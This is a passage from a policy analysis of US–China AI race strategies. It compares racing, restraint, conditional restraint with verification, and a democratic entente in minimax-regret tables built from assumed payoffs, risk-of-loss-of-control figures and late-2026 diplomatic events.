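The entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies wins the lead and then sets the terms, owes much of its prominence to an essay Amodei published in October 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes a coalition that secures its own supply chain, scales up quickly and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use its military superiority as a threat and a share in the benefits of AI as an incentive. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

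The case for this strategy, with what Amodei added in 2026, consists of three claims that could be true or false separately.

#### The coalition can gain a larger lead

Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and judged in January 2026 that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. But a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in AI. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up with a paused America in about six months, the coalition would have to turn its hardware advantage into a much longer lead in models. It would also have to keep the controls in place, and Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even these.

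#### The coalition will spend its lead on safety

The 2024 description of the entente has no such step. In 2026 Amodei proposed that denying chips to autocracies would give the democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. These aims conflict, as Amodei admits, because every month of extra care shortens the lead. Companies inside the coalition would also race one another, and Amodei would rely on common laws and industry standards to restrain them.

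Tegmark's objection applies mainly to this claim. He argues that "scaling quickly" means racing to build AGI, and that if the West does it, China almost certainly will too, with both sides cutting corners on safety. In the tables, the coalition's risk of losing control is k times p. Amodei's hopes imply a k well below 1. If Tegmark is right, the entente amounts to racing with allies, and k is close to 1.

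Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at between 10 and 25 per cent. But he also regards AI-powered authoritarianism as "too terrible to contemplate", and someone who fears a rival's victory that much will accept more risk to prevent it. A reader who commented on *The Hopium Wars* thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

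#### The rival will eventually accept terms

This claim has the least support. By 2026 Amodei could not see how to convince authoritarian countries to stop if the democracies did, and wrote instead of a coalition strong enough to contain them. In the same essay he raises the possibility that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. An autocratic government that expected the coalition to take this view would have little reason to trust a bargain that left it weaker. It might prefer sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect from a state facing a rival's monopoly.

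If the coalition gained its lead but used none of it for safety, and the rival never agreed to terms, this row would amount to racing with better odds of winning and the added burden of running an alliance (e in the tables).

### Two strategies left out

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend deterrence by threatened sabotage. A state following this strategy would keep developing AI without seeking dominance, spy on its rival's projects, and disable any that looked like a bid for dominance. It would begin with covert tampering and cyberattacks, and might turn to strikes on data centres if those failed. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

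Adding this row requires estimates of how likely the home state is to spot a dangerous project in time, how likely sabotage is to work, and how likely it is to start a war. MIRI doubts that a state would spot such a project in time and worries that sabotage could start a war. It also points out that states that had given up on dominance might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

An extra row might not be enough, because Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the stand-off already exists. Burying a data centre deep underground would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a rival could disable the home state's project too, which would lower the payoff of racing, and perhaps of entente, in every column where the rival was willing to attack.

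The other omitted strategy comes from the research organisation RAND. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

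In a regret table, resilience would mainly raise L, the payoff when the rival wins safely. Suppose that it raised L from its base value of 30 to 45 but also took 5 points off every cell. It would be a net gain wherever the chance of a safe win by the rival was above one in three, since a third of 15 is 5. But Frelinger and Mueller do not tie their strategy to any particular pace of development, so it isn't a complete rule in the sense used here. It works better as an addition to one of the four rows, with that row shown both with and without it.

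Adding either one could also change the regrets of the existing rows, an awkward feature of the minimax regret rule that a later section discusses.

### Where American policy stood in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the United States was talking to China about AI while tightening limits on what China could buy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

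"Super intelligence" in the dialogue's name just means AI, so the name does not imply talks about halting superintelligence. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the new term for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's announcement, reprinted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue".

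Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Washington also hoped to exchange standards for testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. When the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The United States had tightened its export restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

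The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work by 28 November, when *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered the agreement.

These announcements fall well short of conditional restraint. They set no limit on training or research that an inspector could check, and they don't make the American pace depend on the Chinese one. A channel for reporting incidents would be useful under any of the four rules. The chip restrictions come from the entente strategy, but the announcements provide for no joint allied lead and offer no terms for China to accept. They are also bilateral, so they give little evidence of what allied governments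 would do.

Racing is the row, of the four, that most resembles American policy. In April, MIRI described the prevailing approach as light-touch, with companies making the main decisions, and the autumn agreements did not commit those companies to slow down.

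## Defining the rival types that form the columns

Each column represents a type of rival, defined by how it ranks four outcomes. In mutual restraint, both sides hold back. The rival wins if it races while the home state holds back, and loses if it holds back while the home state races. Otherwise, both race. The rival ranks these outcomes as it sees them beforehand, so "winning" includes whatever risk of losing control the rival thinks it would run.

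| Rank | Cooperative rival | Opportunistic rival | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mutual restraint | Winning | Winning |
| 2 | Winning | Mutual restraint | Racing together |
| 3 | Racing together | Racing together | Mutual restraint |
| 4 | Losing | Losing | Losing |

The rival types in the three columns differ only in where they rank mutual restraint. The cooperative rival ranks it first, as in a stag hunt. The opportunist ranks it second, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the determined racer ranks it third, as in the game called Deadlock.

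In a single round without inspections, the opportunist and the determined racer would both race whatever the home state did. But the opportunist prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so the prospect that the home state will detect cheating and race in response can deter it. The same threat does not deter the determined racer, because it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

All four outcomes have to be on the list. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money but be no worse off. The memo therefore favoured building. It never mentioned that neither side might build, and Jervis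 notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. In a regret table, the same mistake would leave blank the one cell where holding back might have been the best choice.

### Greedy states and insecure ones

Scholars of international relations sort states in a similar way. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building military advantages, showing resolve and weakening its economy. An insecure state is harder to deal with because of the security dilemma, which Jervis describes as a situation where one state's efforts to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. Andrew Kydd models states that cannot tell which type they face, and treats trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the terms used here, that is a belief that the rival is cooperative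 and not opportunistic.

The cooperative rival resembles a state that only wants security, and the other two resemble greedy states. The match is only approximate, because how a government ranks the outcomes depends on what it believes about the danger as well as on what it wants.

### One government, three beliefs

One type of rival has no wish to conquer anyone but fears being at another state's mercy. It also sees restraint as a large sacrifice, because it wants AI for economic growth and medicine. On the usual scale, it values a safe win at 100, mutual restraint at 60, a safe win by the other side at 30 and loss of control at 0. Its own estimate of the chance that a race ends in loss of control is q, whether one side races or both do. It gives itself an even chance of winning if both race.

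| Rival's estimate q | Winning | Racing together | Mutual restraint | Resulting type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 61.75 | 60 | Determined racer |
| 25% | 75 | 48.75 | 60 | Opportunistic |
| 50% | 50 | 32.5 | 60 | Cooperative |

Losing ranks last in every row. This government's preferences do not change, but it is a determined racer when q is below about 8 per cent, an opportunist from there to 40 per cent, and cooperative above that.

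The same numbers give the chance of detection that would make cheating not worthwhile, assuming that detection leads to an even race:

(winning − mutual restraint) / (winning − racing together)

When q is 25 per cent, this is 15/26.25, so the rival holds back if it thinks the chance of detection is above 57 per cent. When q is 5 per cent, the threshold is more than 1, so no inspection system could make the rival hold back. When q is 50 per cent, the threshold is negative, so the rival would hold back even without inspections. The home state's estimate of the probability that an opportunist will hold back is d (base 80 per cent).

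A low estimate of the danger doesn't by itself make the rival a determined racer. If the rival valued mutual restraint at 80, as the home state does, it would always prefer that to racing together, which could never be worth more than 65. It would be cooperative above a q of 20 per cent and an opportunist below it. Where inspections are poor, though, an opportunist that expects to escape detection races just as a determined racer does, however peaceful its aims.

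Abraham and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming in their model that both countries perceive the risks the same way. Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand what is at stake, and argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to defeat a great power's army should also see how dangerous it would be to lose control of it. The inference is sound, but a government might not draw it. A government that believed in the power of superintelligence but not the danger would be the hardest rival to restrain, while one that believed in neither would have no reason to race for it.

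In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, so the fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Beliefs can also change. A frightening accident might turn an opportunist into a cooperative rival, and a run of reassuring safety results might do the reverse. Governments change too, and Jervis warns that leaders content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to it.

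### How each type responds

The table below shows what each type does when it meets each of the home state's strategies.

| Home state's strategy | Cooperative rival | Opportunistic rival | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Races too, but late | Races from the start | Races from the start |
| Unconditional restraint | Holds back | Races, because the home state will not respond | Races from the start |
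| Conditional restraint | Holds back | Holds back if it expects detection, and otherwise cheats | Races from the start, and the home state follows late |
| Entente | Races late and with fewer chips, unless the coalition's terms reassure it | Races with fewer chips, and accepts terms if it expects to lose and cannot cheat | Races with fewer chips and refuses terms |

The cooperative rival starts late because it was holding back. It has to notice that the home state is racing, decide what to do, and gather the chips and people for its own project. The delay improves the home state's chance of winning, but it may also make the race more dangerous, since a government that starts behind has an extra reason to cut corners. In this column, the rival is assumed to be able to see when the home state is holding back. If it couldn't, it might race out of fear. Jervis adds that a hunter who will starve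 without food today may abandon the stag hunt for a rabbit even if he trusts the other hunters.

The entente cell for a cooperative rival is the most debatable. The coalition's supporters see its lead as protection, but the rival may not. Jervis gives the example of Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, who told the king before the First World War that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Grey was right about Berlin, but the Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel. A peaceable rival that loses its supply of chips to a coalition seeking military superiority could reasonably conclude that a race has begun.

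### Why "the rival races" is the wrong column

The two-move models label their columns with the rival's action, so they treat a cooperative rival's response as fixed, whatever the home state does.

In the cell where the home state races against a cooperative rival, it can do worse than it would have under mutual restraint. Suppose p, the risk of loss of control, is 30 per cent. Even if the rival's late start makes the home state certain to beat it, racing is worth at most 0.7 × 100 = 70. Mutual restraint, which this rival would have kept to, is worth 80, so racing carries a regret of at least 10.

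If the same events go in a column headed "the rival races", the alternative to racing is to hold back while the rival wins, which is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21. Racing is the better choice, so its regret is zero. The regret of 10 disappears because the rival in this column would have raced anyway, even though the home state started the race in the events described.

Experience will not necessarily correct a home state that has misjudged its rival's type. If the home state races, the rival follows, and intelligence reports confirm it. But all three types race when the home state does, so it learns little about which type it faces, except perhaps from how quickly the rival began. Conditional restraint reveals more, because a cooperative rival and a determined racer respond to it differently.

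*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates two problems that action columns conflate. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and misperception is imperfect observation of its actions. Uncertainty about preferences belongs in the columns, while imperfect observation affects the payoffs within them through the quality of verification. Statements of intent can also be misread. When China's defence minister said that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, Americans took it as an escalation, but the Chinese side maintained that it restated the existing position.

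### Which type does China resemble?

China's official statements sound cooperative. At the Shenzhen meeting in November, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). In its account of their September talks, China also proposed continuing the AI dialogue and working together to prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump, by contrast, warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

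If Xi means this, the Chinese leadership takes loss of control seriously, which would make it more likely to be cooperative. But a rival gives up almost nothing by making such statements, and all three types have reason to make them. An opportunist would gain the most from a reputation for caution, since it hopes others will hold back.

The two governments are at least talking. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before the Shenzhen meeting that the countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Experts from both countries also discuss AI's dangers in unofficial talks at think tanks and universities, as Ruwitch described in September (*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026)). These contacts could change what each side believes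 about the risk, but they don't yet show much about what either would give up. Berkowitz noted that when the governments announced their channel for reporting AI incidents, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

China's chip policy could fit either a racer or an insecure state. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that the United States would license for sale there, because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne). A determined racer might want independence from American suppliers, but a government in a great hurry would presumably buy every good chip it could get, and Bessent thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. An insecure state facing American export controls would also want its own chips, whether or not it wanted to win a race.

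Bessent also said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that American laboratories' best defence was to keep their lead. If the charge is right, it is evidence of hostile use of AI, but it does not show how Beijing would rank mutual restraint in a race to superintelligence. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that China was trying to win over other countries with open-source AI. This does not show Beijing's ranking either, because a country can compete hard for customers and influence and still prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

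China is also responding to what the United States does. The latest American chip restrictions also cover chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that these restrictions could strain the truce between the two countries. Even a cooperative China would probably be building up its AI now if American policy looks like racing or an entente.

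*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), an article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also advises against ruling out that they will. Better evidence of a rival's type would come from a concession that a determined racer would refuse to make, such as letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres or capping its training runs. The agreements announced by late November required neither, so the table keeps all three columns.

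### When to add a column

Some rivals fit none of the three types. A government may want restraint while its laboratories want to press on. Abraham and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that countries guide their firms' choices. Jervis similarly argues that if a military-industrial complex values weapons for their own sake, even states content with the status quo will find it hard to cooperate.

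A divided rival does not always need its own column. Suppose it behaves like a cooperative rival with probability w and like an opportunist otherwise, and that w is the same whatever the home state does. Each payoff in its column is then a weighted average of the payoffs in the other two. The best of these averages cannot exceed the average of the two best payoffs, so

regret against the mixture ≤ w × regret against cooperative + (1 − w) × regret against opportunistic

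Adding a column that mixes existing columns cannot raise any strategy's maximum regret, so the choice stays the same. In the earlier example with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, an even mixture of the two columns gives payoffs of 5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. The regrets are then 0 and 3.5, which are below the existing maximums of 1 and 8.

A new column matters when the divided rival behaves in a way that no mixture of the original three columns captures. American racing might give the laboratories more influence in Beijing, so that a government that would otherwise have held back starts racing at once instead of late. The United States would then lose mutual restraint and also face a prompt competitor, so the regret from racing could be larger than in any of the original columns. Or a laboratory might continue in secret while both governments held back, in which case even mutual restraint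 would carry a risk of loss of control.

Extreme types can have a large effect because minimax regret does not depend on how likely each column is. The same small example could include a rival that would give in as soon as the home state raced but conquer it otherwise, with payoffs of 0 for cooperating and 9 for defecting. The maximum regret of cooperating would then rise from 1 to 9, while that of defecting would stay at 8, so the rule would switch to defecting. Adding a second rival that would cooperate if the home state did but start a nuclear war if it raced, with payoffs of 10 and 0, would raise the maximum regret of defecting to 10 and switch the rule back to cooperating. Few people would think either rival likely, but the strategy the rule selects depends on which of them the table includes.

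Savage required that the possibilities behind large regrets not be nearly incredible, and this test therefore also applies to columns. One practical version is to include a type only if a well-informed adviser would seriously argue that the rival belongs to it. The determined racer passes because, to be one, a government need only expect to lose a lot through restraint and think loss of control unlikely.

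## Filling the cells: a complete table at 10 per cent risk

Four strategies and three rival types make twelve cells, and about a dozen assumed numbers are enough to fill them. The numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates. Evidence supports some of them, but others, such as the cost of running a coalition, are little better than guesses.

| Quantity | Base value |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0 |
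| Safe win for the home state | 100 |
| R, mutual restraint | 80 |
| L, safe win for the rival | 30 |
| p, chance that an all-out race ends in loss of control | 10% |
| Chance of winning by racing | 90% against a cooperative rival, 60% against the others |
| f, chance of winning a race joined late | 50% |
| d, chance that verification keeps an opportunist compliant | 80% |
| Cost of verification | 2 |
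| Chance of winning with a coalition | 90% against a cooperative rival, 70% against the others |
| k, coalition's risk of loss of control as a multiple of p | 0.75 |
| e, cost of running the coalition | 10 |

If nobody loses control, a race ends in a win worth 100 or a defeat worth L. A safe race that the home state wins with probability w is therefore worth

V(w) = L + (100 − L)w = 30 + 70w

V(w) rises by 7 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in w. Loss of control has a value of zero, so multiplying V(w) by 1 − p accounts for the risk.

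### What restraint and defeat are worth

R and L depend on what a government wants, so they are the hardest numbers to defend. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower. In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country and sole strategic control is worth another 4, so a safe win is worth 5, an equal share of control 3 and a safe defeat 1. On the scale used here, these values become 100, 60 and 20. Gan admits that no evidence guides them.

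Roussel and colleagues set zero at a different point on their scale, because in their model the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the gain from a win. If the loss is twice the gain and the loser of a safe race gets nothing, their payoffs convert to 83 for a mutual pause between equals and 67 for a safe defeat. In one variant, a safe defeat is worth 0.3, which converts to an L of 77, not 30. An L of 30 describes a home state that dreads the rival's victory, though not quite as much as Gan's countries do.

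R also has to include any danger that remains during a truce. Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a verified deal to slow AI down. Even with such a deal, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). At that risk, a truce that ended safely would have to be worth 94 for R to be 80. At the 10 per cent risk in Gan's mutual pause, it would have to be worth 89.

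### The danger of an all-out race

Expert estimates of the danger vary so widely that 10 per cent is as easy to attack as to defend. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10 per cent. This adds little support for the 10 per cent figure, because the models probably repeat what people have written, including the results of such surveys.

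The survey question also covers the future in general, including futures where governments cooperate, while p applies only if there is an all-out race. Aarne and Petrie make this point and choose 10 per cent for a world without coordination, which they consider roughly consistent with an overall median of 5 per cent. Roussel and colleagues choose 15 per cent, partly because an earlier survey had found a 31 per cent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes.

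Some people at AI companies give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, a condition similar to the one used for p. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues as it is.

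The table uses the same p whether one country races or both do, so in the table a home state that joins a race does not add to the risk. But in Gan's example, the risk doubles from 20 to 40 per cent when the second country joins.

### The chances of winning

The United States leads China by six to nine months in AI models and has about seven times as much computing power, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at only around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These figures do not convert directly into a chance of winning, but they are consistent with a home state that is ahead and could lose its lead. For such a state, a 60 per cent chance of winning is a moderate figure.

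Under the contest function from Roussel and colleagues, with their σ of 0.1, a home state with a 60 per cent chance of winning an even race would have an 87 per cent chance against a rival that paused throughout. A cooperative rival would eventually join the race, so the base value of 90 per cent slightly favours racing. If the home state paused throughout while its rival raced, the home state's chance would fall to 25 per cent. Conditional restraint means joining late, so f should lie between 25 and 60 per cent, and the base value is 50.

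Gan's model shows why f might change during a truce. The follower starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from ideas and methods that spread from the leader. It gains less from these as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years a cheating follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The home state might do better than 50 per cent if it found the cheating quickly in the first year, and worse if it found it slowly in the third.

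A follower that catches up can still lose the race, though. In one case Gan describes, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a three-year pause. The follower overtakes the leader, but its own research is so slow that the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage first.

### Whether verification works

The value of d is a judgement about the rival's decision, so it can be high even if inspectors would miss many cheats. With Gan's payoffs, the earlier formula shows that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent. At that rate, a rival with those payoffs would have nothing to gain from cheating, even though it would escape detection 68 per cent of the time.

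Several estimates support a high d. Kokotajlo says that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that splitting a secret training run across many small sites would probably not hide it. The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10 per cent in its scenario and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down even if the covert project failed.

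Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of the case. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that data centres with at least 10,000 H100-class chips are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, because they need large and unusual cooling plants. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. If a government hides its chips, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, but it did not allow for later detection. A d of 80 per cent assumes that an opportunist would usually find such a project too small or too risky.

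The base cost of verification, 2 points, is low. It may be about right in money terms, since Kokotajlo expects verification to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But an article in War on the Rocks argues that every additional measure of assurance may also expose strategically valuable information. Costs are also much higher in Gan's example, where the monitoring needed to deter the follower at the start costs each country 0.86, or about 17 points on the scale used here.

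### What a coalition adds

Allies and chip controls raise the home state's chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent against a rival that races from the start. In the contest function, that increase requires about double the lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. In Gan's model, cutting either the follower's own research or the ideas it picks up from the leader gives the leader more time. Against a cooperative rival, the chance stays at 90 per cent, on the assumption that the rival's late start already causes most of the delay that chip controls would.

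A k of 0.75 means that the coalition removes a quarter of the danger by using part of its lead to work on safety, which Amodei hopes will happen and Tegmark doubts. The cost e, set at ten points, is not based on any measurement. It equals what the home state would gain from an extra 14 percentage points of winning chance. The row also assumes that no rival accepts the coalition's terms, so it leaves out the bargain at the end of Amodei's plan. If an opportunist is expected to accept them, the value in the opportunist cell should be higher.

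### From assumptions to payoffs

| Payoff formula | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 93(1 − p) | 72(1 − p) | 72(1 − p) |
| Unconditional restraint | 80 | 30(1 − p) | 30(1 − p) |
| Conditional restraint | 78 | 75.4 − 13p | 65(1 − p) |
| Entente | 83(1 − 0.75p) | 69(1 − 0.75p) | 69(1 − 0.75p) |

One cell from each row shows where the formulas come from.

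If the home state races against an opportunist, both start at once and the home state wins 60 per cent of the time. A safe race is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72, and a 90 per cent chance of keeping control reduces that to 64.8.

If the home state chooses unconditional restraint against a determined racer, it never responds and the rival races alone. The rival wins unless it loses control, so the payoff is 0.9 × 30 = 27.

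Conditional restraint against an opportunist has two branches. The rival complies with 80 per cent probability, in which case mutual restraint is worth 78 after subtracting the cost of verification. Otherwise the rival cheats and the home state joins the race late with an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.9 × 65 = 58.5. The payoff is 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 58.5 = 74.1. The second branch includes no verification cost, assuming that inspections stop once the race begins.

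An entente that faces a determined racer wins 70 per cent of the time. Deducting 10 for the coalition reduces V(0.7) from 79 to 69. The coalition's risk of losing control is 0.75 × 10 per cent, or 7.5 per cent, so the payoff is 0.925 × 69, or about 63.8.

At a p of 10 per cent, the full set of payoffs is as follows.

| Payoff at p = 10% | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|---|
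| Racing | 83.7 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Unconditional restraint | 80 | 27 | 27 |
| Conditional restraint | 78 | 74.1 | 58.5 |
| Entente | 76.8 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Best available | 83.7 | 74.1 | 64.8 |

These payoffs give the following regrets.

| Regret at p = 10% | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Unconditional restraint | 3.7 | 47.1 | 37.8 | 47.1 |
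| Conditional restraint | 5.7 | 0 | 6.3 | **6.3** |
| Entente | 6.9 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

### Why conditional restraint comes out ahead

Conditional restraint has the smallest maximum regret, 6.3. Its regret is highest against a determined racer, because the home state loses time on an agreement that would not hold. The delay cuts the home state's chance of winning from 60 to 50 per cent, which lowers its expected payoff by 7 points in a safe race and by 6.3 after allowing for the 10 per cent risk.

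Racing is the best reply to two of the three types of rival, but it has a larger maximum regret because of the third, the opportunist. An opportunist would probably have kept to an agreement with inspections, so the home state has started a race worth 64.8 when it could have pursued a truce worth 74.1.

Unconditional restraint fails badly against both rivals that race. The payoff is 27 in each case, but the regret is larger against the opportunist because conditional restraint could have achieved much more there. The contest function allows a country that pauses throughout a 25 per cent chance of winning, but giving the home state that chance would still leave a maximum regret of about 31.

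Racing dominates entente at this level of risk. Against a rival that races from the start, the coalition's better odds add 7 points, but running it takes away 10. The coalition also cuts the risk of losing control by 2.5 percentage points, which is not quite enough to make up the difference. Racing also dominates unconditional restraint, since racing earns 83.7 against a cooperative rival and unconditional restraint earns 80. A dominated row never contains the best payoff in a column, so removing both rows leaves the other regrets unchanged. The remaining choice is between racing and conditional restraint.

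In the cooperative column, the home state's best reply is to race, even though the rival would gladly hold back. By the definitions used for the columns, this makes the home state an opportunist at 10 per cent risk, and a rival with the same values, odds and beliefs would be one too. A cooperative rival must therefore fear the race more than the home state does, or care less about winning it.

Conditional restraint beats racing by only 3 points. If verification subtracted 4 points instead of 2, both strategies would have a maximum regret of 7.7, and with any larger deduction racing would have the lower maximum regret. Subtracting the original 2 points even after the agreement fails would narrow the gap to 8.3 against 8.9. A government that regarded inspections as a serious leak of secrets could accept every other number in the table and still choose to race.

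### A simpler model with similar numbers

Aarne and Petrie ask a narrower question: once two powers have an agreement, does either gain by secretly breaking it? They give mutual cooperation a value of 1 and winning the race a value of U(W). Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. The first to defect wins with probability P(W | D), so cooperation is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

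In their example, U(W), the value of winning, is 1.5 and the risk of doom is 10 per cent. The agreement then holds as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, because a state that wanted unlimited resources might value winning at 2 to 10, while one content with what it had would value it at close to 1.

These values put R at 67 and L at 0 on the scale from 0 to 100. Aarne and Petrie concede that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They add that correcting this could make defection more tempting. Raising L to 30 and leaving R at 67 lowers their threshold from 74 to 63 per cent. Raising R to 80 as well brings it up to 84 per cent. The home state's 90 per cent chance against a cooperative rival is still higher, so racing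 is the best strategy in the first column.

As in the earlier two-strategy models, a stable agreement can still fail the regret test. Suppose that if both powers defect together, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.675 in those models' units. Breaking the agreement then has a smaller maximum regret than keeping it once the first defector's chance of winning passes 62 per cent, although the agreement stays stable up to 74 per cent.

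They write that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if the risk of doom exceeds 1/U(W), which is 67 per cent in the example. Their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), or 33 per cent. This slip does not affect the 74 per cent figure.

### A checklist for auditing a regret table

1. Find out what the risk figure measures, over what period and on what conditions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of losing control of AI.
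2. Mark each input as a measurement, a figure from someone else's scenario or a guess. Gan does this in a table that labels each parameter as a target, an assumption or a fitted value.
3. Before borrowing a payoff from another model, find out which outcome that model sets at zero.
4. Check that the rival is the same type all the way down each column.
5. Follow every cost and risk through all the cells where it belongs. A truce may be dangerous too, and inspections may cost something even when they fail.
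6. Look for missing moves and players. Roussel and colleagues list several that their own model lacks, including a country that keeps developing AI with more attention to safety, a third contender, and a loser that carries on building after the race is over.
7. Recalculate the regrets from unrounded payoffs, and check that every column has a zero.
8. Compare the winner's margin with the uncertainty in the inputs. If a small change in a guessed number reverses the choice, report that number alongside the result.

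## How the choice changes with the estimated risk of losing control

At a 10 per cent risk of losing control, conditional restraint has the smallest maximum regret, 3 points less than racing. Racing ranks first at 2 per cent and third of the four strategies at 30 per cent. With the other base values unchanged, the switch from racing to conditional restraint happens at a risk of about 7.6 per cent. Published estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so the choice depends on which estimate is used.

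### The tables at 2 and 30 per cent

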